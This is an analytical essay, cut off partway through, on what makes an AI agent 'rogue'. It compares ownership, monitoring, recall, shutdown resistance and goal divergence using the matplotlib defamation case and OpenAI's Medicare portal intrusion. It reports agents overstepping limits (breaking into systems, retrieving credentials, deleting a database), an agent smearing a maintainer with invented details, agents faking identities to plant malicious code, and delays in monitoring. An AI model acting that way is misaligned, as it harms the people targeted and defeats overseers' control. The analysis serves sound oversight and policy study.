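# What makes an AI agent rogue: five competing criteria

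## What "rogue" means, and the five criteria proposed for it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools, over many steps, to reach a goal that somebody gave it. People call an agent "rogue" when it seems to be no longer under human control. The word covers situations as different as an agent that nobody remembers starting and one that works against the people who run it.

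In 2026 people disagreed over whether the word "rogue" applied to the same events. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Indian Express put the word in quotation marks in its headline, *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) defined a rogue agent as one that acts beyond its assigned task. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spoke of "significant loss of control events", as Hindustan Times reported, while specialists described to The New Indian Express programs that pursued an objective past limits their makers had taken for granted. None of them denied the break-in, but they differed over which fact about it, if any, made the word appropriate.

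Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who teaches software engineering at IIIT-Hyderabad, used flight booking to explain agents to The New Indian Express. A conventional AI system can list the flights between Hyderabad and Bengaluru, while an agent can take in a traveller's preferences, search and compare flights, pick one and book it. Suppose a travel agency uses such an agent. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The travel agency, which started the agent and gave it its task, is the deployer. Each running copy is an instance, so if the agency starts forty copies, it has forty instances of one model, and a fault in the model can appear in all of them. The owner is the identifiable person or organisation that answers for what the agent does. This is usually the deployer, but if the agency goes bankrupt while its server keeps running, the agent no longer has an owner, even though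 the agency deployed it.

Tudor poor law applied the word "rogue" to vagrants, and an Act of 1572 counted able-bodied people with neither land nor master among rogues and vagabonds. By the nineteenth century, English speakers also used the word for an elephant that lived apart from its herd and did damage. The word was therefore associated with both belonging to nobody and doing harm long before it was applied to AI, although an elephant can live alone without doing damage.

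### Definitions in circulation

Yoshua Bengio defined a "potentially rogue AI" in his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, listed "Rogue Agents" as the tenth entry, ASI10, in its top ten risks from agents, which drew on more than 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarized that entry when they launched the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses "rogue deployment" for agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The latest definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its press release of 21 September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines "loss of control" and does not use the word "rogue".

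| Term and source | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "Potentially rogue AI", Bengio, 2023 | An AI system, acting autonomously, that could do catastrophic harm to a large share of humanity | Potential for catastrophic harm |
| "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025 | Agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" | Goal divergence, in the wide sense of departure from intended function |
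| "Rogue deployment", METR, 2026 | A set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission | Absence of monitoring, or of permission |
| "Loss of control", Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026 | A situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system | Absence of recall, whether or not the agent resists |

A system meets Bengio's definition if it could cause a catastrophe, even if it never does anything wrong. When he wrote the essay, he thought no AI system that dangerous existed yet. His argument for worrying anyway starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer with human learning ability would then surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any person. Developers already know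 how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues goals. If those goals did not guarantee that it would avoid harming humanity, it could do catastrophic harm and so meet the definition. Bengio grants that such harm is not inevitable, but he answers that nobody yet knows how to build sufficiently aligned systems (ones whose goals reliably fit human needs and values), and that a large gap in power between an AI and people would magnify the effects of a small mismatch in goals.

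Under Bengio's definition, an AI can be rogue even if it does what its builder wants. He thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is someone deliberately building one with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fall outside his definition unless one thinks they could have harmed a large fraction of humanity.

OWASP's entry concerns conduct. The example that Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach to it is the "Replit meltdown", a 2025 episode in which a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In its training lesson *Rogue agents*, the security company Snyk defines such agents more fully as malicious or compromised agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically. Snyk also warns that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable by itself while the pattern does harm, so a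 control that checks actions one at a time may pass them all. Microsoft's rundown of the ten risks likewise describes harmful behaviour "beyond intended scope". All these wordings depend on someone's intention, without specifying whose.

The gap matters when people apply the entry to real events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, codes an incident as ASI10 when an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, "including adversary-operated agent use". An agent that faithfully follows a criminal's instructions therefore counts as rogue, although "self-directed action" would seem to exclude it. The ten categories also overlap heavily, with 964 codes assigned to 451 incidents, a little over two each. The codes classify failures by mechanism, not severity, so even a correct ASI10 code gives little indication of how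 dangerous the incident was.

The Korea Times' everyday definition is wider still. It would cover a booking agent that reserves the right flight but also adds a seat with more legroom without being asked. The agent has acted beyond its task, but it seems excessive to call the whole agent rogue for an unsanctioned action, meaning a single act that nobody authorised.

The UN panel's definition concerns what people are able to do to a system, and it requires no bad intent on the system's side. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence in Eurasia Review, gives a hypothetical case in which an operator suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. We can tell that control has failed without settling what the software was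 "trying" to do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says loss of control can result when a system has a misaligned goal, is able enough to pursue it, and has surroundings that leave it room to do so. These causes are better kept out of the definition, because a broken off switch can also leave people unable to control a system that has no misaligned goal.

The difficult word in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's definition is "reliably". People did halt the July incident, but the panel holds that this gives no assurance about more capable agents. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it also declines to estimate how probable a severe loss of control is or when one might come. Other people use "loss of control" far more loosely. Hindustan Times reported that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control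 incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026. A rate that high presumably includes many cases in which somebody simply stopped the agent.

None of the four definitions rests on ownership. Ownership comes up in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, an interview with Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Joseph expects that many agents will act with full autonomy and "lack principals who can control them or are accountable for their actions" (a principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts). To shut off such an agent, he says, people would have to trace the harmful act to it, locate its hardware and whoever is responsible for it, and have a way to force the hardware off. So although ownership and recall are different things, in practice recalling an agent depends partly on finding whoever is responsible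 for it.

### The five criteria

With the terms in place, each criterion fits in a sentence.

- No owner: nobody can identify a person or organisation that answers for what the agent does.
- No monitoring: nobody, and no system that alerts somebody, examines what the agent does soon enough to act on it, even if a log exists.
- No recall: nobody can stop every instance of the agent and withdraw its access.
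- Shutdown resistance: the agent acts to prevent or delay its own shutdown.
- Goal divergence: the agent pursues something that its deployer did not ask for and would reject.

Ownership, monitoring and recall concern the people around an agent, so an inspector could in principle check them without watching the agent do anything. Shutdown resistance and goal divergence concern the agent's conduct. Goal divergence also differs from error. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, contrasts a system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request with a capable system whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's. More competence tends to reduce wrong answers, but it can make a conflicting goal worse because the system pursues it more ably.

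Two hypothetical agents show that the criteria have little to do with one another or with danger. A student sets up an agent to look up the campus libraries' opening hours every morning and post them on a web page. She graduates and forgets about it, but it keeps running on an old machine, using a freely downloadable model. Nobody knows who owns it, checks what it does, or knows which machine to unplug. It has never resisted a shutdown, and it does exactly what she asked. Three of the five criteria flag it, although the worst it can do is send someone to a closed library.

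Suppose that thieves copy a developer's model and use it to run an agent that empties strangers' bank accounts. The police know the thieves' names. The thieves follow every transaction on a screen and can stop all the instances within a minute. The agent shuts down on command, and its conduct shows no goals beyond its deployers' instructions. It is not rogue under any of the five criteria. It would be if the criteria were applied to the developer instead of the thieves, because the developer can neither monitor nor recall the stolen copy. But the criteria would then depend on who has a right to run the agent, and an agent run by a gang that bought its model legally would still not count as rogue.

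Small changes to these two agents show that an agent can meet one criterion without meeting another. If the student had left her name on the machine, the agent would have an owner but still no monitoring. If she followed its posts on her phone but could not remember where the machine was, she would be monitoring an agent that she could not recall. Shutdown resistance and goal divergence seem the hardest to separate, since most deployers would reject an agent that resists shutdown, but a deployer can also order an agent to resist. If the thieves tell their agent to keep running when the hosting company tries to cut it off, it resists shutdown while doing what its deployers want. An agent may also pursue an unwanted goal for weeks and still stop as soon as somebody tells it to. An agent that resists shutdown may still be recallable, because its resistance can fail.

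### Four questions for each criterion

A criterion for calling an agent rogue is useful if it helps people decide which agents to worry about. One test is whether it flags the dangerous ones. Danger here means the harm to be expected from an agent if nobody does anything new about it. A dangerous agent that a criterion fails to flag counts as a miss, and the stolen model is a miss for all five criteria.

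A criterion should also avoid flagging harmless agents, as ownership, monitoring and recall all do with the library agent. Harmless agents probably outnumber dangerous ones by a wide margin, so even a fairly accurate criterion would produce mostly false alarms. In a made-up example where 10 of 1,010 agents are dangerous, a criterion that flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest raises 58 alarms, 50 of them false. Investigators would find a dangerous agent about one time in seven, and might stop looking.

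The criteria also differ in whether they can be checked before an agent does harm. Anyone with access to the records can find out beforehand whether an agent has an owner. Goal divergence may become apparent only through the harmful act itself, and a criterion that works only in hindsight is useful mainly for writing incident reports.

The criteria call for different responses. An agent without monitoring needs somebody to watch it, and an agent that resists shutdown needs a switch it cannot reach. If both are called rogue, the person who has to act cannot tell from the word which is needed. Finding an owner for the library agent would probably solve the problem, because the owner could unplug it. Finding one for the stolen model would not help, since the police already have the names.

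## No identifiable owner: the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. For about six days nobody could say who was running the agent. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

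People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had been receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they required a human to show that they understood any new code. Fully autonomous contributors were a newer problem. OpenClaw, a program that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer and give it a written personality, had come out about two weeks earlier.

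The agent, called MJ Rathbun, used an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep their code. On 10 February, Shambaugh closed its request to change the library. The request proposed a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written that issue for beginners to practise on, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anybody.

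The agent replied with a link to its own blog, where it had posted about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh says the agent went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, guessed that he felt threatened, searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its blog.

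Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh puts this six days after the attack, which would be about 17 February.

The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator instructed the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often, so that the operator could read about the work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After hearing about the complaints, the operator told the agent "you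 should act more professional", and said this was the only correction. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

Most of this rests on the operator's word. One clause of the statement even reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where the context calls for "did not". Shambaugh had a record of the agent's public activity on GitHub but not of its exchanges with the operator. The activity continued day and night for 59 hours, which is good evidence that nobody was typing everything by hand. But the attack came eight hours in, and the operator could have sent one short instruction during that time. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) made the same objection, that without the prompt we don't know the agent was autonomous.

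Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He is also unsure whether the operator or the agent added the line "Don't stand down" to the agent's personality file, which OpenClaw calls a "soul" document, since both could edit it. The copy the operator supplied matches the one on the agent's blog, except that the blog's copy lacks the last several lines. But the operator could post to that blog, so the match proves little.

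### Four situations that people call "no owner"

An agent can meet the ownership criterion in at least four ways.

- **No owner exists.** The deployer has died or gone out of business and nobody has taken over, as with the bankrupt travel agency in the previous section. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, raises the further possibility of AI systems with no human principal that run themselves on poorly monitored computers. (Some people also build software that is meant to have no controller, which is mainly a problem of recall.)
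- **The owner exists but is unknown.** Somebody set the agent running and could turn it off, but nobody outside knows who. The forgotten library agent belongs here too, since the student still exists.
- **The owner is known but disclaims the agent.** Everybody agrees whose agent it is, but the owner argues that it acted by itself.
- **Several parties each hold a part.** One company trained the model, another wrote the software around it, somebody else wrote the instructions and a fourth party rents out the machine. Each can point to the others.

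Each case needs a different remedy. If the owner is unknown, someone has to identify them, but identification doesn't help if the owner is known and has denied responsibility in court. If there is no owner, someone has to take ownership of the agent or persuade its host to stop running it.

Lawyers have mostly written about owners who deny responsibility for what their agents do. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan et al., 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper on whether a developer, deployer or user can escape civil liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney quoted in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility this way. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign because an AI system is not a legal person and guilt commonly depends on knowledge and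 intent.

When several parties share an agent, the facts are often hard to establish. Srinivasan (2026) points out that exchanges between agents are typically opaque, unlogged and hard to reconstruct. A court dividing the blame may therefore be unable to find out which party's agent did what.

The agent MJ Rathbun had an owner, but outsiders didn't know who that was and so had no one to turn to. The operator read the agent's reports and answered its messages throughout, and could presumably have switched it off on the day of the attack. Ownership is an odd property to attribute to the agent, because whether it "had an owner" depended on whom you asked.

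When the operator wrote to Shambaugh, it became less clear whether the agent was rogue, although the program had not changed. Shambaugh could now ask the operator to shut it down, and he did. The agent's GitHub account went quiet, though the program could have carried on under another name. But Shambaugh still didn't know who the operator was, so he had nobody to sue. The agent stopped being rogue on the day of the message if identifying an owner means finding somebody who responds, but not if it means knowing who that person is.

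*Incident 1373* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database's collection of reports of harm involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown, although Shambaugh's post about the operator is among its six reports. The database's editors seem to have required a name. The entry also lists MJ Rathbun itself as a deployer, which makes the agent answerable for itself and doesn't give much help to anyone looking for a person to hold responsible.

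The case also had traces of disclaimed and divided ownership. The operator's statement amounts to admitting ownership of the agent while denying responsibility for the attack. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so each of those companies held part of the ownership, as did the makers of OpenClaw. None of this prevented anyone from finding the operator, but it would matter if Shambaugh sued.

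### How anyone would find the owner

An investigator would probably start with account records. A platform such as GitHub would normally hold an email address and the network addresses used to sign in, which a court can order it to hand over. But MJ Rathbun's operator had given the agent its own accounts and run it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the operator's personal data. Records of such accounts may lead only to the agent's invented identity, unless the operator once signed in carelessly. The public activity that Shambaugh analysed with a reader's help could show that a program was probably at work, but not whose it was.

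Bills are harder to avoid. The operator is a customer of any company that rents them a machine or charges them for a model. MJ Rathbun's operator told Shambaugh that switching between models meant that no one company had the full picture. Each additional company is another place where a payment might lead to a name, but an investigator would first have to know which companies to ask, and staff at any one of them would see only some of the agent's requests. An owner who wants to hide could pay with a stolen card. Running a freely downloadable model at home requires no hosting company or model account, and might leave no payment record more distinctive than an electricity bill.

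Shambaugh also devised a test for anyone who claimed to operate the agent. The claimant would send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. This would help rule out impostors by showing that the claimant controlled the account, but the agent could have posted the key itself. The test also works only if the operator wants to prove the claim. Shambaugh did find clues to the operator's location and demographic, but he kept them private because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive.

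Others have proposed building the link to an owner into the agent beforehand. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes a unique identifier that ties an action to the agent and to its user, developers and deployer. It also suggests attaching an "agent card" with further information about the agent. A later paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024), proposes giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier, as each Boeing 747 has, and letting anyone who deals with the instance look up information about it.

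An identifier could therefore help with divided ownership as well as unknown ownership. An agent may split a harmful task among other agents it starts, so that none of them appears to do much wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) suggests that an identifier could link these sub-agents to the original. It compares the identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator restrict one program without stopping the others.

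All this depends on owners using the identifiers. Chan and his co-authors suggest that websites and services could refuse to deal with agents that have none. They concede that this is easier for services that only agents use, and matplotlib's maintainers want contributions from people. If GitHub had demanded identifiers from agents in February, an operator who wanted to stay hidden could have let the agent pose as a person. Identifiers also carry risks for honest owners. Attackers could use one to single out an agent and its user, and thieves can steal identifiers, so that the record would name an innocent owner.

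A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity, registration status and actions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An agent certified by a recognised body would be presumed compliant unless an opponent showed otherwise. NIST had already made agent identity a research priority in February, the month of the attack. A register of this kind would probably identify a careless owner quickly, but it would identify one determined to stay hidden only if enough services turned unregistered agents away.

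### Testing the criterion

The main argument for the ownership criterion is that a person harmed by an unowned agent has nobody to warn, sue or order to stop. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh the same week, in an article containing quotations that its reporter had generated with AI and falsely attributed to him. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Nobody could get a retraction or an apology from MJ Rathbun's operator, so Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a public rebuttal. He thought he was unusually well prepared to do this and that the next thousand targets would not be.

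The argument is slightly overstated, because parties other than the owner can intervene. The agent's account and blog were both on GitHub, which could have suspended them without knowing who the operator was. That would have removed the attack but left the program running on a machine that nobody outside could locate.

The criterion can also give an early warning. Matplotlib's rule that a human must stand behind new code is a kind of ownership check, though the maintainers adopted it to save volunteers' time. The rule kept MJ Rathbun's code out of the library, but it could not have prevented the attack, because the agent wrote the blog post in response to the refusal.

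The lack of an identifiable owner is a poor measure of danger because it flags too many harmless agents and misses too many dangerous ones. An abandoned bot that posts library opening hours meets the criterion as fully as MJ Rathbun did. Shambaugh wrote of a surge of contributions from coding agents but called the attack the first of its kind, so most agents without a named owner presumably just submit mediocre code.

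The ownership criterion's misses are more serious. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain their agents in the weeks before 24 August. Each organisation was running the agents itself and was easy to find. The AI Security Institute's tests included a close parallel to the matplotlib case. Live Science reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing false identities and manipulating its maintainer. Malicious code in a shared project could harm everyone who installs it, which seems considerably worse than an insulting blog post. Yet the ownership criterion counts only the matplotlib agent as rogue, because a government institute was running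 the agents in these tests.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face briefly met the criterion, in the sense that Hugging Face had to find out whose they were. AI Frontiers notes that people eventually traced them to OpenAI and warns that an attacker who covers their tracks would be harder to find. Tracing the agents gave Hugging Face someone to complain to, but it did not make them any less able to break into systems.

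A defender of the criterion can reply that it is meant to measure accountability, not danger. It tests whether other people can make somebody answer for the agent, and a society may want that for every agent even if most are harmless, just as we require number plates on cars that will never hit anyone. This reply seems right, but it supports registering agents more than it supports calling the unregistered ones rogue, if people will hear the word as a warning.

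Accountability could still reduce danger indirectly, because an owner who expects to be held responsible for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The effect can't be very reliable, since well-known organisations with a great deal to lose had some of the worst incidents of 2026. It may be stronger where an owner has noticed the harm and is deciding whether to let it continue. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the complaints and let the agent run for days, and might have found that harder to do if the account had identified them.

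## No one monitoring: the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI copied non-public files from an Australian government website, and nobody at the company noticed for almost eight weeks. OpenAI had started the agent while training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release, so the agent had an owner throughout. METR's phrase "without human knowledge or permission" only partly describes this case, because OpenAI knew the agent was running but not what it was doing.

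OpenAI trains its models on research questions of the kind users might ask, to make them better at finding and interpreting public information. According to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), this agent was asked about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI meant its models to answer from published statistics, but the agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this order of events in a timeline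 based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

Inside the portal, the agent ran commands, read source code, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (passwords, keys and the like). When OpenAI first wrote to Services Australia, it said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed any credentials, but by late September it listed them among the things the agent had retrieved. The review was presumably unfinished when OpenAI sent the first email. If so, a month after recording the incident, the company still didn't know exactly what its agent had taken.

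The agent does not seem to have reached anybody's medical records. Australian officials said the portal holds only aggregate Medicare statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. Medicare looks like the worst of the four because it is the only one where OpenAI describes its model running commands on the agency's system.

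### Fifty-four days to notice, eighty-three to tell

The table gives dates in Australian eastern time.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
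| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |
| 6 October | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answers for it at a hearing in Sydney | 109 |

Some reports give slightly different dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's detection of it to 11 August. Both are probably Californian dates. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days, but that mixes a Californian date with an Australian one. Allowing for the time difference, the agent got in late on a Thursday morning in California, when OpenAI's staff were presumably at work.

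OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to report it. Only the first delay is a failure of monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that staff had seen the matter as a technical one and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That explains why the email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, but not why it took a month. He also promised that OpenAI would in future notify people even when it did not fully understand a situation, so it probably spent part of the month trying to understand this one.

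For those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a vulnerability in a government system and the government did not. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, although that doesn't show that Altman knew about the vulnerability. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between somebody detecting a vulnerability and somebody exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His figure may apply mainly to widely known vulnerabilities and so overstate the danger here, but a month is still a long time to leave one open.

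The discovery also owed a good deal to luck. OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing only because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Albanese said in September that investigators would ask why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His government has since published the 18 recommendations of its review but not the findings, so the public still doesn't know why the systems missed it.

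### What counts as monitoring

People use "monitored" for at least four arrangements. The travel agency with its forty booking agents may simply keep a record of every booking. It may also run software that checks the record and sends an alert when, say, an agent books a flight costing more than £2,000. An employee may read those alerts when they arrive, or the alerts may sit unread in a folder. The employee who reads one may be free to switch the agents off, or may have to wait for a manager to do it.

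A file by itself isn't monitoring, and software that sends alerts adds little if nobody reads them. It also matters that someone can switch the agent off, though this is a smaller requirement than recall, which involves finding and stopping every copy.

OpenAI clearly had records of the agent's activity, since it could work out in August what the agent had done in June. Its review, which goes back to November 2025, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's timeline. Kwon told the hearing that the company had 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) under review and had informed more than 100 organisations. If keeping records were enough to count as monitoring, the Medicare agent would have been monitored from the start.

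It is less clear whether any software was checking the records in June. OpenAI says it has "expanded" its monitoring, which suggests that it had some before. It also says its current systems would have detected the agent's activity and paged a team to review it urgently. Any monitoring in June evidently did not lead anyone to review the activity. The software may not have been looking for agents entering outside systems, or it may have raised an alert that nobody followed up; this is unclear from OpenAI's statement. There is also no sign that a person read an alert about the agent before the August review.

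OpenAI had authority over its own training run, and in September it paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. But its statement does not identify anyone who could have stopped a single agent on 18 June, or indicate how quickly they could have done it. According to Services Australia's documents, the access took place between about four and five in the morning, so a person might have had an hour or less to read an alert, understand it and act.

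Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in a way they should not. He said this had allowed OpenAI to warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. It isn't clear from his reported words whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from the alarm. Either way, it is far better than 83 days, but it measures how quickly OpenAI gave the warning, and an agent that needed only an hour would have finished long before then.

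Services Australia had similar gaps. Its security operations centre works day and night, yet it missed the agent. OpenAI's email alerting the agency went unread for about 35 and a half hours because staff checked that inbox once a day.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also gave evidence. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar intrusions into Australian government sites. This is reassuring about the past if the search was good, but like OpenAI's August review, it was done after the event and doesn't show whether anyone was monitoring the agents while they worked.

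### How many agents nobody watches

Figures on ordinary agents are poor. *Australia lags peers on AI observability, Dynatrace says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,202 technology leaders around the world by Dynatrace, a company that sells software for observing what computer systems do. Of their organisations, 87 per cent used AI agents in observability and IT operations, but only 27 per cent had visibility into the agents' decisions.

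Mitchell's report doesn't specify whether the 27 per cent with visibility is a share of all 1,202 organisations or only of the roughly 1,046 that use agents. In the first case, about 325 organisations have visibility, and 69 per cent of those that use agents lack it. In the second, 73 per cent lack it. Either way, roughly seven in ten organisations that use such agents cannot see why the agents do what they do.

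Dynatrace has an obvious interest in this result, since it sells the remedy. "Visibility" also differs from monitoring. An organisation that can't see an agent's reasons might still get, and promptly read, an alert whenever the agent touches a system it should leave alone, while an organisation with a dashboard showing every decision might have nobody looking at it. The survey covers agents in IT departments, where people are probably better at watching software than elsewhere, so the figure for agents in general could well be worse. Mitchell also reports that 44 per cent of respondents were aiming for fully autonomous operations, which would leave fewer people placed to notice anything.

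It is hard to say whether MJ Rathbun was monitored, because its operator read its reports but denied having seen the attack on Shambaugh before it appeared. The answer depends on how often somebody looked and at what.

### What the criterion predicts

The best argument for calling unmonitored agents rogue is that any harm they do is likely to continue longer before anyone knows about it. Suppose one of the travel agency's agents begins to overcharge customers by a total of £200 a day. Customers lose about £200 if somebody checks daily, but £10,800 if nobody checks for 54 days. An agent's expected harm depends roughly on how likely it is to go wrong, how much damage it then does each day, and how many days pass before somebody stops it. Monitoring mostly reduces the number of days.

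In the Medicare case the agent seems to have finished in about an hour, so a check at the end of each day would not have protected any files. But with such a check, Services Australia could have closed the hole almost twelve weeks earlier. OpenAI would also have known in June, some weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, that an agent in training was capable of entering someone else's system to answer a research question. OpenAI added network restrictions and live monitoring after it learned what its agents had done, so it might have added them sooner.

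The drawback is that the criterion flags many harmless agents. In the first section's made-up population of 1,010 agents, ten are dangerous. If seven in ten of the harmless ones are unmonitored, like the student's forgotten library agent, the criterion flags 700 of them. Even if it also flags all ten dangerous agents, only one in 71 flagged agents would be dangerous.

The monitoring criterion misses some dangerous agents. The thieves in the first section watched every transaction their stolen model made, and more monitoring of that kind would only help them steal.

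The criterion is also odd as a description of the agent. Suppose the employee who reads the travel agency's alerts goes home at six and returns at nine the next morning. On this criterion, forty agents become rogue every evening and stop being rogue every morning, though nothing about them has changed. Albanese's government did call the Medicare agent "a rogue AI agent" in its press release on the review, but because it had "infiltrated" government websites. If an OpenAI employee had noticed the agent and stopped it after ten minutes, ministers would presumably still have called it rogue, had they heard about it.

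A defender of the criterion can accept all of this and say that it is the point, because any deployer can put somebody in charge of watching its agents. The forty booking agents are riskier overnight, and the agency can fix that by paying for a night shift. OpenAI seems to have gone from finding out after 54 days to having a live alarm in a few months, without needing a new kind of model. The criterion can also be applied before anything goes wrong. Somebody with access to OpenAI could have asked on 17 June who was watching its agents in training, and might have learned that the monitoring was inadequate before any agent reached the Medicare portal.

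The reply seems right about what deployers ought to do, but monitoring billions of runs is harder than it suggests. People cannot read them all, so software has to choose which ones a person sees. If the software flagged one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 alerts, which a team could read. If it flagged one in ten thousand, there would be 100,000 alerts, and the team would probably start skipping them. Stricter filtering reduces the number of alerts but misses more real intrusions.

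A deployer also has to want to monitor its agents. Australia plans to set up a regulator that can impose penalties and to make AI companies report incidents, with legislation due in parliament in 2027, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. A duty to report could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI kept quiet. It would have done little about the preceding 54 days, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and one that fears penalties might prefer not to look. The review seems to have recognized part of this problem, since it recommended exploring protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

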